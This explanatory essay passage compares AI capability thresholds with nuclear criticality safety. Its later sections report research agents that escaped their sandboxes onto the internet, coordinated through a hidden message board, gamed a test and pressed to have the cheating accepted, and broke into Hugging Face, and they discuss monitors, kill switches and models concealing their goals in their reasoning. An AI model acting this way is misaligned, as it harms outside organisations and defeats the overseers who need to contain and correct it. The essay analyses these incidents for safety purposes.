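Pace is also the right thing to measure for a feedback threshold, because the acceleration is itself the danger. For a use threshold, such as help with a pathogen, pace is only a substitute for knowing the distance to the threshold.

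Amodei thinks that slowing down AI development by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from studying them. He accepts that "slowing down merely postpones the danger" was a good argument in 2023, when models were so weak that studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. His case is persuasive for research on existing models, but weaker for problems that appear only in more capable models, since a slower pace also delays the chance to study those.

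A company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. Amodei opposes a complete halt partly for this reason, and expects the embedded evaluators, like the supervisors inside some banks, to check whether rivals keep their promises. Anthropic has begun to admit such evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Amodei concedes that companies can't legally arrange some of the other steps without help from governments. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also supports pacing through government incentives and agreements between companies, and promises detailed proposals soon.

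A speed limit averaged over a year would also not prevent a jump within a single training run. After a jump like the one to Mythos Preview, a company could stay within the annual limit by waiting, but the new ability would already exist. Limiting the size of each step would work better. OpenAI's decision to delay its largest run until it had studied smaller ones is an example.

A speed limit, like a distance limit, needs a scale, whether perplexity or another measure. Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos Preview on Anthropic's index, or about a month of progress. But on CoBench it is 8 points ahead, about a quarter of the way from Mythos Preview's score to the level at which Anthropic expects AI to replace its researchers.

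## What happens when a threshold is crossed

If the estimate, the margin and the discipline all fail, safety depends on the sixth premise of the argument from critical mass to capability thresholds, which is that people can detect the crossing and survive it. This is easier for criticality engineers because a chain reaction only slightly past k = 1 grows slowly, and many excursions stop on their own.

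### Delayed neutrons and prompt criticality

Nearly all neutrons from fission are prompt, meaning they appear almost instantly. With uranium-235, about 0.65 percent are delayed. These delayed neutrons come from unstable fragments of the split nuclei, some of which release a neutron within a second and others only after a minute or more.

Suppose an assembly has a k of 1.001, and a prompt neutron takes a ten-thousandth of a second, on average, to cause the next fission. If every neutron were prompt, 10,000 generations would pass each second, and the reaction would grow by a factor of about 22,000 in the first second. But the prompt neutrons alone give a k of 0.9945, so the reaction can't grow until the delayed ones arrive. It therefore takes about 40 seconds to double, which is long enough for an operator to insert a control rod.

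An assembly is prompt critical when the prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction. This happens at a k of about 1.0065 with uranium-235 and about 1.002 with plutonium-239, which releases about a third as many delayed neutrons. At a k of 1.0075, the uranium assembly in the example would double roughly every 0.07 seconds. Nobody can react in that time, and a falling control rod is usually too slow.

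The largest prediction error in Los Alamos's five criticality training runs was 0.003. That is less than half the distance between critical and prompt critical for uranium but more than the distance for plutonium, so experimenters can't rely on delayed neutrons alone for safety.

### How excursions end and whom they harm

When a system goes past prompt critical, the heat from the burst of fission usually ends the burst. Metal expands, so more neutrons escape. A solution also expands, and radiation splits some of its water into gas bubbles, which lower its density further. Once k falls below 1, the burst dies away, typically within a fraction of a second and after only a tiny part of the material has fissioned. The burst releases far less energy than a nuclear explosion, but it can kill someone standing beside the vessel.

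Not every system behaves this way. In the Chernobyl reactor, steam bubbles raised k, because graphite slowed the neutrons and the water mainly absorbed them. A solution that has shut itself down can also start again when the bubbles escape and the liquid cools. At Tokaimura the reaction went on for about 20 hours, until workers drained the cooling jacket, whose water was reflecting neutrons back into the vessel.

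Distance protects people whatever the assembly does. At a quarter of a mile, spreading alone cuts the radiation dose to about one 160,000th of the dose at one metre, and the air absorbs some of what is left. In the foreword to the review by McLaughlin and colleagues, Paxton contrasts the harmless bursts in Los Alamos's remote-controlled assemblies with a fatal accident in a processing area there, where safe practices, rather than shielding or distance, were supposed to protect the operators.

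Processing plants also have criticality alarms, which detect the radiation from an excursion and signal everyone to leave at once. An alarm can't prevent the first burst, which sets it off, and it may come too late for the person nearest the vessel. It reduces the harm to people further away and to anyone who would otherwise stay for the later bursts, which in a long excursion can produce more fissions than the first. An alarm protected the Mayak operator who left when it first sounded, but not the two men who went back in at Wood River Junction.

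### What AI developers have instead

Every criticality excursion releases radiation, so an alarm can respond to the crossing itself. There is no similar signal when a model gains a dangerous ability. Developers find out by testing for the ability, as OpenAI did when it judged that Astra had reached its Critical threshold, or by monitoring what the model does, which can only reveal abilities it has already used.

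The closest equivalent to the delayed neutrons is the time between a model gaining an ability and that ability causing harm. Training takes weeks or months and people decide when to release a model, so a developer who tests often may have plenty of time. The developer has much less time once the model is working as an agent with tools.

Developers can't rely on anything like the heat or bubbles that slow a chain reaction, because using an ability doesn't make a model less capable. They have a form of shielding in the sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside it. Three metres of concrete block the same fraction of the radiation however far an assembly goes past critical, but a sandbox is software, so it gives less protection against a model that is better at finding software flaws.

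### Crossings during training and testing

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 happened while OpenAI was testing its models' ability to attack computer systems. The main cause was a research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | An agent gains unintended internet access during training |
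| Late May | An internal team notices some of this behaviour |
| July 4 and 5 | Agent activity crashes a shared internal service, and OpenAI opens a security investigation |
| July 8 | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, but agents regain internet access |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly reports an intrusion |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
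| July 20 | OpenAI links the activity to Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The decisive alert came 54 days after the first unintended access and eight days after the break-in. Hugging Face had gone public three days before the alert. The crash in early July worked a little like the bubbles that interrupt a chain reaction in a solution, since the agents' own activity caused the interruption and they, like the reaction, started again. The agents did so within days.

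OpenAI could have acted much sooner. The leaders who dealt with the crash didn't know about the message board that agents were using to communicate, or understand its significance, although another team had seen signs of it in May. The laboratory at Mayak made a similar mistake when it recorded the correct uranium content but didn't pass it on. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests.

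METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings for July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident. About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, took part in the unauthorised communication. They found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the cheating accepted. Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to the report's opening, reposted by beSpacific (2026).

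The harm was limited. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. Afterwards OpenAI paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, and restored them case by case. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the run.

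### The pause of September 2026

On September 20, another OpenAI research model reached the public internet during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. It was supposed to answer questions by searching a stored copy of the web. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

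Detection had therefore improved from weeks to minutes, but stopping the model took five times the 30 minutes staff had to rule out a false alarm. OpenAI's written safety argument for the run had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded (quoted in IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). The first assumption was wrong, and although the second was right, detection alone didn't stop the model.

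OpenAI at first stopped only the affected run, but later extended the pause to all training and testing of its most capable models and to any use of them with tools. The pause, counted from September 20, lasted until October 1. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops. *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that OpenAI won't resume training the model involved and plans a fresh run with better alignment.

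OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection, and a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model is online, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt any research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. If the system itself fails, the models also halt. Zinn's weighted rod at Chicago worked on the same principle, since it would fall into the pile unless someone held it back.

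The 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic rule decides to intervene. If that decision had come as soon as a person acknowledged the alert on September 20, the run would have ended about 16 minutes after the first question. If staff had used their full 30 minutes to check for a false alarm, the run would have ended after about 43 minutes. Control Room removes most of the delay that occurred in September, but not the time it takes to notice a problem and judge how serious it is.

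Other incidents took much longer to come to light. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government statistics website in June, and that the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records.

### Crossings in internal use

Developers often let their own staff use a model before the public can. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access after staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed.

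OpenAI then built new tests from the failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. It had previously checked whether each individual action was allowed, but a series of allowed actions can lead to a bad outcome. The company reports that models which did better on the new tests also behaved more safely in real use.

This crossing was recoverable because the company knew who was using the model, could withdraw it, and had records that could be used to work out what had happened. But it also showed that the tests meant to come before any use were not good enough, so the staff's own work became part of the experiment.

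### Crossings after release

A developer that runs a public model on its own computers can cut off access, but it can't take back what people have already obtained from it, such as a working attack on a computer system or instructions for a weapon. If the model is open-weight, anyone who has downloaded it can keep running it and remove its safeguards.

Even a model that isn't open-weight may be hard for its company to shut down completely. Stan reports that large models run in data centres around the world, that engineers design these centres to keep working when one part fails, and that the company may not control all of them. American politicians have nevertheless proposed compulsory shutdown mechanisms. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced after the Hugging Face breach, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a dangerous system to slow down or stop. A rival bill would leave the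 decision with the companies. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered officials to promote a kill switch for frontier models and check regularly that it works. The failure of an automatic stop in September is a strong argument for these checks.

In one respect, however, a released model can be safer than the same model in a laboratory. OpenAI ran the July tests without many of the safeguards it applies to public products. When it later repeated that kind of test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Public misuse is a separate danger, and those safeguards have to withstand people trying to defeat them.

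### Whether a first crossing can be a lesson

Developers generally expect to learn by giving models more freedom in stages and correcting what goes wrong. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". METR wants the whole industry to learn from such failures. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that companies log every incident in which an agent clearly violates people's intentions and investigate the most serious ones in depth, including the apparent motives behind them.

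Criticality safety developed partly through accidents, which led experimenters to work by remote control and plants to replace vessels of unsafe shapes. OpenAI's record also gives some support for learning from incidents, since the company detected September's incident far sooner than July's. But on August 26 OpenAI wrote that it had built controls to ensure that a single compromise would not be enough for unauthorised internet access, and a model got online again twenty-five days later.

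Critics think this approach works only while the systems are too weak to do irreparable damage. Yudkowsky has argued that people have to get alignment right on the first attempt with a sufficiently capable system, because a failure would leave nobody able to try again. Such a system might also behave well as long as people could correct it. Its good behaviour in earlier tests would then be poor evidence of what it would do later, and its first visible failure could be irreparable.

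Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, compares AI to bacteria that double every hour in a dish. The colony takes a day or two to become visible, then covers the whole dish within hours, growing from an eighth of the dish to all of it in the last three. If AI progress is like this, people may not recognise the problem until most of the time to deal with it has gone.

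Amodei accepts much of the critics' premise, since he fears what a more capable group of badly aligned agents could do. But his case for slowing down depends on people being able to learn from models that can fail without causing a catastrophe. This requires a range of ability in which failures are serious enough to notice but mild enough to correct. For uranium, the corresponding range runs from a k of 1 to about 1.0065. Nobody knows how wide the range is for AI, or whether a new architecture would pass through it slowly enough for anyone to notice.

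Learning from a failure also means finding out why it happened. In July, the agents described much of what they were doing in their written reasoning, and some even noted that the intrusion was probably unauthorised. OpenAI's monitors were very good at spotting the behaviour afterwards from this reasoning. But Fortune points to research at Anthropic and elsewhere which found that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real goals. Pachocki told the magazine that OpenAI had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning. If that effort fails, developers may stop a dangerous model in time but not learn enough to prevent the next one.
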